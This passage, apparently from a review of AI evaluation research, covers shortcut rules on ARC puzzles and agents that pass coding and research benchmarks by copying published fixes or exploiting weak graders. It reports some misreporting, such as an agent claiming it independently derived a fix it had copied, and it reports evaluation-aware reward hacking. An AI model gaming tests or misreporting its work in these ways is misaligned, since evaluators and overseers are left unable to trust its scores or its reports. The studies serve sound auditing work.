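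Newer models also do very well when answers are hard to guess. Most answers in *TheoPhysEval* are long decimal numbers or sequences of whole numbers, so guessing can't explain how GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 right. Recall may still play a part, because Astra solved 46 without web access, and Chandra and colleagues take this kind of result as a sign that models have memorized much of the physics literature. They graded only final answers, so they can't say how often an agent recalled a formula that it could have derived.

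But for many of these problems, remembering the published formula isn't enough. On the problem that moves from five dimensions to four, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged, and both answered incorrectly.

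## Do models that solve abstract puzzles find the rule the designers intended?

Experts can disagree about which skill a chemistry question targets. Abstract puzzles leave less room for disagreement, because the solver's main job is to find a rule that the designer already knows. The best-known collection is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids in which the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule from these pairs and apply it to a new grid, and the output counts only if it is exactly correct.

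ARC has no written rules, which makes it difficult to check whether a model has learned the intended logic, as *Implicit Rule Induction with Test-Time Task Embeddings in ARC-like Tasks* (2026) points out. ConceptARC, which Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell published in 2023, suits the question better. It covers 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "above and below", with ten puzzles per concept and three test grids per puzzle, or 480 test grids in all. Its designers supplied the intended rules. They also made the puzzles easy for people, so that a solver who grasps the concept should have little trouble applying it.

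### Grading the rule as well as the grid

Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked models to produce an output grid and state the rule in words. Their paper, *Do AI Models Perform Human-Like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?*, has since been retitled *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*. The models saw each grid either as an image or as rows of digits, with one digit per color. The researchers compared them with people from the 2023 study, who saw images, built the output grid and described their rule.

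Raters sorted the rules into three classes:

- Correct-intended: the rule fits the demonstrations and captures the intended idea.
- Correct-unintended: the rule fits the demonstrations but misses the intended idea.
- Incorrect: the rule doesn't fit the demonstrations.

To check the labels, four raters independently classified 192 of the rules. Pairs of raters agreed on an average of 84.8% of these rules, with a mean Cohen's kappa of 0.70.

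In one puzzle, the grid contains several shapes stacked vertically, and the solver should remove the top and bottom ones. One person stated the rule in those terms. OpenAI's o3, working from digits, proposed removing any object that touches the highest or lowest non-empty row. Working from images, it proposed deleting the highest and lowest colored components. The raters classed all three rules as correct-intended, even though o3's output grid was wrong when it worked from images. The rule o3 proposed from digits isn't quite equivalent to the others, because it would remove two shapes if both reached the top row. The raters therefore had to decide how much such differences matter.

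In another puzzle, the solver should extract a shape from a patterned background. When given the grid as digits, o3 looked for the one color missing from both the first row and the first column, then cropped the grid around it. This rule fits the demonstrations but would fail if the shape were in the first row. The raters classed the rule as correct-unintended.

Some rules depended on the digits used to label colors. In an "above and below" puzzle, o3 recolored cells according to which color was labeled with the largest number. The labels are arbitrary, but in both demonstrations the color that mattered happened to have the larger number. In a puzzle about overlapping shapes, Claude Sonnet 4 identified the bottom shape by finding the color that filled the smallest share of its bounding box. That shortcut gives the right output on all of the puzzle's test grids, so it could not have been detected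 from the score.

### Errors in both directions

When the test grids were given as digits and no tools were allowed, o3 solved 77.1% of them, compared with 73% for people. The main comparison of rules is from a setting where models could also run Python code, and o3 solved 75.6%. In that setting, about 27% of o3's correct outputs came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% for people. That share was also about 27% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 19% for Claude Sonnet 4, both of which solved fewer grids than o3.

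With images, o3 solved only 29.2% of the test grids but stated the intended rule on 40.0%. The published percentages allow a fuller breakdown of its results with tools:

| o3's rule and output | Digits | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Intended rule, right grid | 55.0% | 20.4% |
| Intended rule, wrong grid | 2.3% | 19.5% |
| Other or unclear rule, right grid | 20.6% | 8.8% |
| Other or unclear rule, wrong grid | 22.1% | 51.3% |

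When the puzzles were presented as digits, o3's score overstated how often it found the intended rule by 18 percentage points. With images, its score understated how often it found the rule by 11 points, although some of its correct answers still came without the intended rule. Claude and Gemini also stated the intended rule more often than they solved the puzzle with images. Claude stated the rule for 14.4% of puzzles and solved 6.9%, while Gemini stated it for 23.5% and solved 5.8%.

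Much of the models' trouble with images comes from misreading them. Models got the grid size wrong or slightly misplaced objects, and raters saw such errors in 49% of o3's attempts. *Think Visually, Reason Textually* (2025) also found that models do worse when they get ARC grids as images instead of text.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, tried to separate perception from reasoning. When they had GPT-4o describe each image separately before trying to solve the puzzle, its score on Mini-ARC, a set of smaller puzzles, rose from 8% to 20%. They also read the reasoning behind failures on three sets of visual puzzles and attributed about 80% of those failures to perception. That share probably overstates how much perception holds models back, because they attributed each failure to the first step that went wrong. If a model misread a grid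 and would have missed the rule anyway, the failure was counted only as a perception failure.

If ARC is meant to measure only whether a model can find abstract rules, then misreading a grid is what Messick calls construct-irrelevant difficulty, and the image scores are unfairly low. But ARC also requires solvers to apply the rule. A model that reads the grid correctly and states the right rule but produces the wrong output has failed part of the task.

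### How well does the comparison with people hold up?

People saw images, so they could not have used a rule about which color has the larger number. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that people might take the same shortcuts if they saw digits, which nobody has tested. They reply that others have inferred from high scores on the digit version that the models reason with humanlike abstractions, and that they are challenging this inference. Their challenge succeeds, but it doesn't show that models are worse than people at abstraction under equal conditions.

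About 30% of o3's correct outputs with images also lacked an intended rule, so the gap with people remained when both saw images. But this figure is based on only 140 outputs. When o3 had Python, it may also have converted the images back into numbers, and a misread image can produce a rule that looks like a shortcut.

In a separate test of reliance on digits, Beger and colleagues replaced each digit with a symbol such as "&" or "#". On the original ARC, now called ARC-AGI-1, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 77% and 81% in two runs with digits, but 63% and 67% with symbols. A rule about shapes shouldn't depend on the symbols, so the drop suggests that the model depended too much on the standard digits. It doesn't show that GPT-5.2 used numerical shortcuts, because the unfamiliar symbols may only have made the grids harder to read.

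Missing data are a bigger problem. For about 19% of people's correct outputs, raters could not classify the rule because it was unclear or missing. If all of these outputs had come from unintended or incorrect rules, the figure for people would rise from 7% to 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is unlikely, since 91% of the rules that raters could classify were correct-intended, and people who gave no rule may just have wanted to move on to the next puzzle. Still, the true gap could be much smaller than 20 points. The 2023 study also collected no rules for people's wrong outputs, so we don't know how often people find the intended rule but still produce a wrong output.

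A model's stated rule may also differ from the one it used. Beger and colleagues found that the stated rule was consistent with the output grid in over 90% of the cases they examined, for all three models. When a grid is wrong in exactly the way the stated rule predicts, the model probably used that rule, because such a match is unlikely to be a coincidence. Consistency is much weaker evidence when the grid is correct, since the intended rule and a successful shortcut produce the same output. If models do misreport, they probably tend to present a shortcut as an ordinary rule, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it explained its addition, and the 27% figure would then be too low.

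The labels also varied between runs. The researchers ran each of the three models three times on 48 test grids, with digits and no tools. A rule got the same label in all three runs in only 54% to 56% of cases. For o3, the overall rates were 59.9% intended, 31.7% unintended and 8.5% incorrect, so if the labels had been independent from run to run, all three would have matched in

0.599³ + 0.317³ + 0.085³ ≈ 0.25

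of cases. The puzzle therefore has a real influence on what kind of rule o3 finds, but a single label describes one attempt and not the model's settled way of solving that puzzle. Some of the variation must also come from the raters, who didn't always agree about the same rule. The overall rates were much steadier, and the main findings depend on those.

### Newer models

The models in this study are now old, and studies of how models solve the puzzles lag behind the scores of newer models. In November 2026, the *Results* leaderboard of ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC benchmarks, shows GPT-6.2, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and above 92% on its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2.

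Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, tested five models from earlier in the year, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, on 400 ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. They didn't rate stated rules. A model had to use the rule in five ways:

- write a program that carries it out
- judge which of five new pairs of grids follow it
- invent a pair that follows it
- repair a pair that breaks it
- work backward from an output grid to a possible input

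The models solved between 63% and 89% of the puzzles in the usual format, but passed all five tests on only 21% to 58% of them. On 50 new handmade puzzles, they passed all five tests on 1% to 8%.

Passing five tests is harder than passing one, even for a solver who knows the rule. A model with an independent 90% chance on each would pass all five only 59% of the time. To see whether the variety of tests mattered, the researchers took 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had initially passed all five. The model failed at least once in 25.5% of trials when it took each of the five tests once, and in 20.2% when it took a single test five times. Much of the shortfall therefore seems to come from general unreliability, and a smaller part from uses of the rule that the model handles badly.

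They also report that models gave answers that contradicted rules they had programmed correctly. When a model's program was right but its answer to another test was wrong, the program and the answer agreed only 21% of the time. Low agreement is largely to be expected here, because a wrong answer will nearly always disagree with a correct program. Each test also began in a fresh conversation, so the model had to find the rule again. Since a few demonstrations can fit several rules, some answers that broke the designers' rule may have followed another reasonable one.

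*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 1,600 newly generated puzzles for the same 16 concepts, with ten test grids each. A shortcut that works on one grid is less likely to work on all ten. Qwen3.5-27B, the best of the open-weight models tested, solved at least one grid on 93% of the puzzles but all ten on only 23%. Unsolvable puzzles explain little of this gap, since at least one model solved all ten grids on 69% of the puzzles. But the result doesn't show whether a model found only a partial rule or found the right rule and made mistakes in large grids. The study also reports no scores for people.

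Researchers can reconstruct the rule behind a wrong answer without relying on anyone's explanation of it. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) started with a program that solves each puzzle and had a language model propose small edits. They kept an edited program only if it produced exactly the wrong grid a person or model had given. They found such programs for about half of people's wrong answers and for 51% to 63% of those by Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B, depending on the model and its reasoning effort.

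The reconstructed rules were similar for people and models. They tended to be simpler than the correct rule, and some fitted only part of the demonstrations. Programs with added arithmetic, such as doubling a number, explained 10% to 16% of the models' errors but only about 5% of people's, which fits the earlier finding that models exploit numbers. For a small share of errors (1.7% for people and 6.7% for Qwen), the program fitted every demonstration but still gave the "wrong" output, so the solver had arguably found a valid rule that the designers hadn't thought of. A match doesn't prove that the solver used that rule, because several programs can often produce the same grid. The study also covers only wrong answers, while the worry about shortcuts is mostly about right ones.

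ARC-AGI-3, the newest version, replaces the grids with small games that come without instructions. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* compared 160 replays and reasoning traces with a written strategy for each game. Claude Opus 4.7 cleared the first level of one game using the mistaken theory that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, and Opus, still using a mistaken theory of what clicking did, never recovered. Later levels can therefore reveal a wrong theory that was enough to pass an easy first level.

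Both models in that analysis scored below 1%, but GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% a few months later. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra at its highest effort setting needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. It also wrote down the games' rules in its own compact notation. It is therefore unlikely that most of its success came from lucky misunderstandings, although ARC Prize doesn't report how often Astra's rules matched the designers'. When Astra had to rely on notes that others can read, its best score was 62.7%. It reached 99.9% only when it could also keep its hidden reasoning, which ARC Prize could not inspect, from one step to the next.

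## How do agents pass benchmarks without the skill under test?

Suppose an agent's task in a benchmark is to fix a bug in a popular open-source program. The program's maintainers fixed the same bug two years ago, and their fix is on the public web. The agent can pass the tests either by working out what is wrong with the code or by finding the maintainers' fix and copying it.

A model that only answers questions can use only the item and what it learned in training. An agent can also search the web, read files, run programs and sometimes submit trial solutions for feedback. Any of these can earn it credit without the skill under test, so testers have to examine the whole test environment, including the scoring program.

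Agents also leave better records, because the software around the model logs searches, file reads and commands whether or not the model mentions them. Endor Labs, a software security company, describes an agent that found an existing copy of a fix on the test machine. The agent wrote that the copy confirmed a solution it had "reasoned out independently". But the log contains no earlier draft or hypothesis, and the agent's solution matched the copy character for character, including a comment. Action logs can also miss shortcuts, since an agent that remembers a fix from training can write it down without looking anything up.

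Logs can also show that a score is too low. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, studied 13 agents on τ-bench Airline, a simulation of customer service. They found flaws in 25 of its 50 tasks, such as reference answers that contradicted the airline's policy. On average, agents solved 20.8% of all tasks in five out of five attempts, and 40.0% of the sound tasks, so they almost never solved a flawed task all five times. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) describes an error on τ-bench that favored an agent. The evaluators discovered only after testing a ready-made agent that it came with examples taken from the benchmark.

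### From an available route to a misleading score

Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, set out what an auditor has to establish before calling an agent's score misleading. Their chain has three links:

- Exposure: the test environment offers information or control that can raise the score without the targeted skill, such as a readable answer file.
- Use: the agent takes advantage of it.
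- Misleading score: the affected work earns credit, and the score overstates the skill.

Each link needs its own evidence, as these cases show. The third is an illustration, and the others come from their audit.

| Case | Route available | Agent used it | Misleading score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told to search for an efficient sorting method, an agent submits a published one and gets full marks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
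| The expected results are readable, but the agent writes a genuine program | Yes | No | No |
| An agent copies hidden labels into its answer, but the grader gives no credit | Yes | Yes | No |
| An agent submits an empty file and gets full marks | Yes | No | Yes |

In the last case, the agent was supposed to summarize a book chapter. It read the chapter and stopped, but the grader still gave it a perfect score. An auditor who looked only for suspicious behavior would have missed this.

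HackDetect, an auditing tool from Shao and colleagues, works from stored records. It first identifies what the task is meant to test and what the agent may use, then picks out log events that could matter, such as reading a private file. A judge model examines these events one at a time and decides whether each link holds. It must cite exact places in the log, the submitted work and the grader's output, and an automatic check rejects citations to records that don't exist.

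The researchers compared the tool's verdicts with hand labels on 53 traces from Frontier Science, an OpenAI benchmark of scientific research problems. The tool caught 29 of the 38 runs in which an agent had copied from a source, and wrongly flagged 2 of the 12 genuine derivations. In the other three runs, the model had no tools and answered from memory, which the audit doesn't cover. With only 12 genuine derivations, the false-alarm rate could plausibly be from a few percent to almost 50%.

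### What the audit found

Shao and colleagues audited 2,385 traces from 15 benchmarks. They report evidence of unintended routes in 67.0% of Frontier Science traces (331 of 494) and 66.7% of tasks in AutoLab (24 of 36), a benchmark of research and engineering tasks. The two percentages are not directly comparable because one is a share of traces and the other is a share of tasks.

GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 each made 480 attempts on Frontier Science, and the 494 traces are the attempts that passed. In most of the flagged traces, the agent had found the paper behind the question and copied its solution. The flagged share was 65.0% for GPT-5.5 and 69.7% for Kimi.

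GPT-5.5 passed 59% of its attempts and Kimi 44%. Counting the flagged passes as failures would lower those scores to about 21% and 13%. That penalty would be too harsh, because an agent that copied a solution might have been able to derive it. HackDetect checks whether the agent got credit for the copied work, but it can't show whether the agent would have passed without copying.

AutoLab's 66.7% is the share of tasks with an available route, whether or not the agent used it. It therefore describes how the benchmark was built and doesn't measure how often agents cheat. The agent used the route on the sorting task in the table, but on several other tasks it ignored the route and wrote a genuine solution. In 19 of the 24 tasks, the problem was either information that should have been hidden or weak scoring, such as timing a program repeatedly on the same input.

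No other set of traces had a rate above 21.7%, and five had no positive traces. For five of the sets, including those from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, the researchers had selected traces that looked suspicious, so those percentages aren't estimates of how common the problem is on those benchmarks.

### How much do unintended routes raise a score?

To measure the effect on a score, Shao and colleagues define a gap:

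G = S_exploit − S_intended,

where S_exploit is the score with the unintended route and S_intended is the score on the same task without it. Suppose the student who memorized 5,050 has to add the numbers from 1 to 137 instead. If she fails, G is 1. If she turns out to be able to pair the numbers after all, G is 0, even though she answered the original question from memory.

The researchers calculated G only where they had a defensible comparison score, which left five cases:

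| Unintended route | Gap |
|---|---|
| The grader gave full marks to an empty summary | 1.00 |
| A loophole in the scoring of a task from another benchmark, EdgeBench | 0.859 |
| Feedback on repeated submissions to EdgeBench revealed the hidden targets | 0.835 |
| The order of the variables in a dataset gave away the direction of cause and effect | 0.621 |
| Agents found the source papers for Frontier Science questions | 0.447 |

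The reported range of 0.45 to 1.00 comes from these selected cases and is not an average for any benchmark. EdgeBench's developers had published the figures for two of them as examples of failures, and Shao and colleagues constructed the variable-order case as a probe. People notice cases like these because something went badly wrong, so we should expect large gaps.

Shao and colleagues describe the Frontier Science gap as the effect of removing access to the source answers in a hand-labeled subset. Traces that closely matched the source paper averaged 0.850, and the remaining traces averaged 0.403. The difference is exactly the reported gap of 0.447, so the gap may come from comparing runs that used the source with runs that didn't, all of which had access to it. If so, it could overstate the effect of removing access. For example, an agent that spends most of its effort searching for a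 paper it never finds may do worse than one that couldn't search.

### Copying a fix without needing it

SWE-bench and its successors are built from changes that programmers made to real projects. The agent gets the project as it was before the change, and hidden tests check its solution. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain reports on tests at Cursor, which makes a coding tool. An automatic auditor read 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro and found that in 63% of the successful runs, the agent had retrieved the known fix, usually from the public web and sometimes from the project's stored history.

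Jain's team then closed both sources and repeated the test. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6's score fell by less than a percentage point.

These numbers suggest that Opus 4.8 didn't need to copy to solve most of the tasks where it did. Successes with a retrieved fix made up 63% of its 87.1-point score, or about 55 points, but closing the sources lowered the score by only 14 points. If nothing else changed, it would have passed about three-quarters of those tasks anyway. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report a similar result in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. A leading model copied the reference solution on 351 tasks that it solved, and it still solved 237 of those 351 (68%) when the researchers blocked the site it had copied from. Blocking the sources can therefore lower a score fairly little even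 when the model copied often.

Copying rates also vary a lot between set-ups. Shao and colleagues generally used Opus 4.8 too, but found an unintended route in only 14 of 130 SWE-bench Pro traces, even though they had picked suspicious ones. The two teams may have given the agent different instructions, effort settings or web access. Jain notes that the model tried to cheat more often when the team told it to keep working without stopping.

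The 14-point drop isn't a reliable measure of missing skill either. An agent without web access also loses documentation it could legitimately use. More importantly, a copied fix can help an agent pass a test that would reject other correct solutions.

*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes this problem in a set of 500 tasks that experts had screened. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 had not solved consistently and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested could reproduce details of some tasks or their fixes from memory.

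These two problems can combine. On one task, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly ask for, so an agent that worked only from the description could have written a reasonable fix and failed. GPT-5.2 solved the task, and its chain of thought mentions that a later version of the software may have added that parameter. A log of its actions would not have shown this.

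OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro. Later that year, it withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken too. According to The Decoder, one task's description specified a single space, but the hidden test required two.

Dan and colleagues repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and dropped 89. They also cut off the agents' web access and graded each agent's code changes in a fresh copy of the project. The fresh copy matters because some agents that couldn't download a fix had altered supporting software instead, and those alterations didn't show up in the code they submitted. Under these conditions, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the remaining 642 tasks and GPT-6 Astra solved 96.9%. Current agents evidently don't need to look up the fixes, though they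 may still remember some of them.

### When is looking something up the skill?

Programmers routinely look things up, so a test that forbids it may measure a skill that nobody needs. Jain accepts that open access can be part of the task if a benchmark tests how well agents use the context of a real project. It helps to ask whether an agent could get the answer the same way in the situations that the score is supposed to predict. An agent working on a new bug can still read the documentation, but it won't find a published fix.

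Kirgis and colleagues consider the objection that "a win is a win", so evaluators shouldn't care how an agent succeeds. They reply that a benchmark is supposed to predict how an agent will behave in practice, which depends on whether it would still succeed if the conditions changed slightly. This is a good reply if someone uses Frontier Science scores to predict how agents will handle unsolved research problems, because those have no source paper to find. It is much weaker for a company that wants an assistant to locate existing answers, since finding the paper is an accepted strategy for that purpose.

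The distinction is harder to draw when a benchmark tests web search. BrowseComp asks agents to find obscure facts online, so searching is the intended method, but finding a page that discloses the benchmark's answers is not. Anthropic corrected Claude Opus 4.6's score after an improved check flagged 11 unintended solutions. When Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions, the model still got 8 right, so its score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. Anthropic also flagged 11 solutions for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which still got 5 right on the rerun, and its score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%.

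Anthropic discusses these cases in a post on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. This recognition can lead an agent to solve a task in an unintended way. In one run that Jain describes, an agent tried to reproduce a bug using the copy of the program installed on the test machine. The bug didn't appear because the copy was newer than the fix. The agent inferred that someone had already solved the problem and went looking for the solution.

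Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, sort leaks into three levels by what an agent finds. At the mildest level, the agent's search results only point to sites that host benchmarks or exam questions. At the next level, the agent opens a page that contains the question or its original context. At the most serious level, the page also gives the answer.

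The researchers tested agents mainly on medical questions. On MedMCQA, a set of exam questions that many websites have copied, the main agent found the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions online. Web access raised its score from 72.5% to 87.3%, but some of that gain probably came from answer pages rather than medical research. The researchers estimate that leaks inflate scores by up to 4%, with the largest effect on biology and chemistry questions from *Humanity's Last Exam*. They estimated this by comparing questions with and without leaks, assuming that the two groups were equally difficult. That assumption is doubtful because websites may have copied older and easier questions more often.

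*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) has 26 long engineering tasks and lets agents look up as much as they like in a frozen copy of the web, but they can't download code, data or models. Cole and colleagues accepted a task only if it still required substantial engineering after someone had adapted the best public work. Where they could, the task writers ran the closest public tools, and none scored above 0.259 on a scale where 1 is the estimated limit of what is achievable. An agent that copied the best existing method would therefore still be far from a full score. The researchers also gave zero to any run in which deliberate cheating had affected the submitted work. This changed the scores of 8 of the 2,912 runs but didn't affect any model's rank.

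## What strategies appear when thousands of reasoning traces are classified?

Auditors who read agents' logs usually look for something specific, such as a copied fix. Other researchers label everything in a large collection of reasoning traces to find out which strategies models use and which ones go with right answers. These studies follow roughly the same steps:

1. Collect traces and split them into segments, such as sentences.
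2. Choose a coding scheme, which is a list of labels with definitions.
3. Have a judge model label the segments.
4. Have people label a sample, and measure how well the labels agree.
5. Compare how often each label occurs across models, kinds of item, and right and wrong answers.

Coding transcripts with a language model is much cheaper than coding them by hand. Wurgaft and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to code their 4,947 think-aloud transcripts in under two hours, for $74. But all seven language models they tried agreed with the two human coders significantly less than the coders agreed with each other.

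A coding scheme can come from theory or from the traces themselves. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, chose four behaviors that expert human problem solvers show:

- Verification: checking a result.
- Backtracking: giving up an approach that isn't working.
- Subgoal setting: naming an intermediate target.
- Backward chaining: reasoning from the desired result back to what it requires.

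Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, instead read DeepSeek-R1's reasoning by hand and wrote definitions for the stages they kept seeing.

In *The CoT Encyclopedia*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) automated this second approach. Their system extracts the ways traces differ, groups similar differences, and describes the contrast each group represents. They argue that predefined lists of strategies miss much of what models do. They could also predict which strategy a model would use and steer it toward a better one, which raised performance. The format of the data, such as multiple-choice, affected models' reasoning far more than its subject did.

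### One trace coded two ways

In one school math problem, the solver must find the total number of bolts needed for a robe that takes 2 bolts of blue fiber and "half that much" white fiber. R1 wrote several paragraphs before it answered 3. Its trace is classified as follows under the definitions of Marjanović and Gandhi.

| What R1 writes | Stage (Marjanović) | Behavior (Gandhi) |
|---|---|---|
| Restates the problem and what it has to find | Problem definition | None |
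| Says "let me break it down", finds 1 white bolt, and adds 2 + 1 | First solution, or "bloom cycle" | Arguably subgoal setting |
| Says "Wait, let me make sure", and repeats the calculation | Reconstruction | Verification |
| Asks whether "half that much" could mean half of something else, and decides it doesn't | Reconstruction | Verification |
| Asks whether it could mean half of the total, and decides it doesn't | Reconstruction | Verification |
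| Says "I think I'm confident now", and answers 3 | Final decision | None |

R1 checked its answer three times in this trace. The behavior labels make that look careful, but Marjanović and colleagues use the trace as an example of rumination, their term for when a model keeps reconsidering something it has already settled.

Small differences in a definition can also change the counts. *DESIGNER* (2025), which scored web text for signs of reasoning, gives the word "Wait" as an example of backtracking. A judge model that applied this definition literally might find backtracking in the robe trace. Under the instructions in *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026), a step is backtracking only if it reverses course, and R1 never changes its answer of 3. *Critique-GRPO* (2025) counts each behavior at most once per response, so the three checks would count as one. Rates from different studies are therefore hard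 to compare, even when they use the same labels.

### When is a check really a check?

Marjanović and colleagues had GPT-4o label 400 of R1's traces by stage and manually inspected the labels. The traces came in equal numbers from mathematics, questions with misleading context, grammatically confusing sentences and harmful requests. R1 spent about as long defining the problem in all four tasks. The tasks differed mainly in how long it spent reconsidering its first solution.

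One of the longer traces is an example of this reconsidering. The problem is to count the ways 8 people can sit around a round table if Pierre, Rosa and Thomas want to sit together. R1 first treated the three as a block. The block and the other five people can sit around the table in 5! = 120 ways, and the three friends can sit in 3! = 6 orders within the block, which gives the correct answer, 720.

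R1 then fixed Pierre's seat and got 2 × 120 = 240. That count covers only one of Pierre's three possible places in the trio, so multiplying by 3 gives 720 again. R1 flagged the disagreement between its two answers, but in its thirteenth cycle it made the same mistake and got 240 again. A judge model could reasonably label both attempts "verification", although only the first checked the answer with a new method and the second added nothing by repeating the faulty count.

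Models can also check their results without using any of the usual phrases. Gandhi and colleagues saw this in Qwen-2.5-3B, a small model they trained on a number puzzle. At first it wrote remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high", but later in training it just tried one combination after another until one worked. A count of such remarks would have fallen even though the model was still testing its results.

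The stages may not apply to other models either. Marjanović and colleagues found a similar pattern in Qwen3 but a very different one in OpenAI's gpt-oss. They also warn that any resemblance to human problem solving may come from the choice of training data, because R1's developers trained it partly on filtered and hand-corrected reasoning.

### Testing the four behaviors by training

Strategies that are common in right answers may not have caused them. For example, a model may check its work more on problems that are easy for it. Gandhi and colleagues tested whether their four behaviors matter by changing how often models used them.

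Their puzzle was Countdown, which works like the Game of 24 but with varying targets. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. They trained Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B the same way, by rewarding correct solutions. Both models performed poorly at first, but Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama only about 30%. GPT-4o-mini labeled the models' output, and the labels showed that Qwen had used all four behaviors substantially more often than Llama even before this training.

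The researchers then had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write solutions that displayed chosen behaviors, and trained Llama on those solutions before repeating the reward training. Llama then matched or outperformed Qwen. When the examples contained only placeholder text of the same length, Llama stayed at 30% to 35%, so longer output alone didn't help. Examples that displayed the behaviors but reached wrong answers worked as well as correct ones.

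In a further test, Llama again improved about as much as Qwen after training on 8.3 million tokens of mathematical text rich in the four behaviors. A version trained on the same amount of text with few of the behaviors improved little.

The experiment is good evidence that the behaviors help a small model learn from rewards. It is weaker evidence about the effect of each behavior separately, because every set of example solutions that displayed any of the behaviors included backtracking. It also doesn't show that any particular check in a trace led to the right answer.

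When the examples contained all four behaviors, reward training strengthened backtracking and verification but weakened subgoal setting and backward chaining. People also seem to rely little on subgoals in this kind of puzzle. Wurgaft and colleagues found subgoals in only 9.0% of people's transcripts from the Game of 24.

### People and models on the same problems

Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025) made the largest comparison of models with people in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*. They listed 28 elements of reasoning from cognitive science, including logical coherence, self-awareness and forward chaining (reasoning from known facts toward a goal). They used GPT-4.1 to score each element as absent (0), partly present (1) or present (2) in 192,212 model traces.

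To compare people and models directly, the researchers wrote 30 problems that need no expertise. Ten were story problems that required a calculation, ten asked for a diagnosis and a remedy (such as why a close friend is slow to answer texts), and ten were open-ended case analyses. The researchers collected 1,346 usable think-aloud transcripts from 236 people, and one trace per problem from each of 15 models.

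Every element that people used also appeared in the models' traces, and 25 of the 28 scored higher in models. Longer traces contain more elements, however, and the median model trace had 475 words while the median transcript had 326. The researchers therefore adjusted each score s for the number of words w:

s′ = s × log 368 / log w,

where 368 is the median length of all the traces. A score of 2 becomes 1.92 in a trace of 475 words and 2.04 in one of 326. This lowers the typical model trace by only about 6% relative to the typical transcript, so some of the remaining difference may still come from length. People who think aloud also leave out well-practiced steps, as Li and colleagues point out.

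The next table shows how much higher each element scored, on average, when the answer was right than when it was wrong.

| Element | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Logical coherence | +0.79 | +0.17 |
| Forward chaining | +0.86 | +0.54 |
| Verification of a step | +0.24 | +0.58 |
| Evaluation of overall progress | +0.13 | +0.60 |
| Backtracking | −0.03 | +0.22 |

People who got a problem wrong were usually much less coherent than people who got it right. But the models' wrong traces were nearly as coherent as their right ones, so a coherent argument from a model is weak evidence that its answer is right.

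The link between verification and success is harder to interpret in models. Their verification scores were 0.76 lower on case analyses than on story problems, while people's were only 0.16 lower. If models also got more story problems right, verification would correlate with success even if it did nothing to improve answers. The standard for success was also looser on the open-ended problems, where an answer counted as right if GPT-4.1 judged it at least as good as one by Claude Sonnet 4.5.

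The link between a strategy and success depends on the problems. In models, backtracking was associated with success on these 30 problems but with failure on the algorithmic problems in the larger collection. A model that backtracks has usually run into trouble, and whether it recovers depends partly on how hard the problem is.

### Does prompting for a strategy help?

Li and colleagues also tested whether their findings could improve models' answers. For each type of problem, they found the sequence of elements most associated with success. Claude Sonnet 4.5 turned each sequence into instructions, which the researchers put before the problem. They tested 15 models on 50 problems of each of 11 types.

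Accuracy rose from 59.0% to 64.3% for the five most capable models. On dilemmas, where no answer satisfies everyone, the gain was 18.8 percentage points, compared with 9.7 on ill-structured problems. The five weakest models lost 3.6 points on average, perhaps because following a plan while solving a problem is itself demanding.

The instructions changed the answers, but these results don't show that the sequence of elements was responsible. The researchers compared prompts with and without the instructions, and the instructions for dilemmas contained 1,215 words of fairly specific advice, such as identifying the parties affected. A long prompt with equally sensible advice in a different order might have worked as well.

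The grading may also have favored responses produced with the instructions. On problems without a checkable answer, GPT-4.1 compared each response with one by Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model that had written the instructions. If the instructions made responses more like Claude's, scores could rise without better reasoning. This is a particular concern for dilemmas, where the gain was largest.

### Argument structure and accuracy

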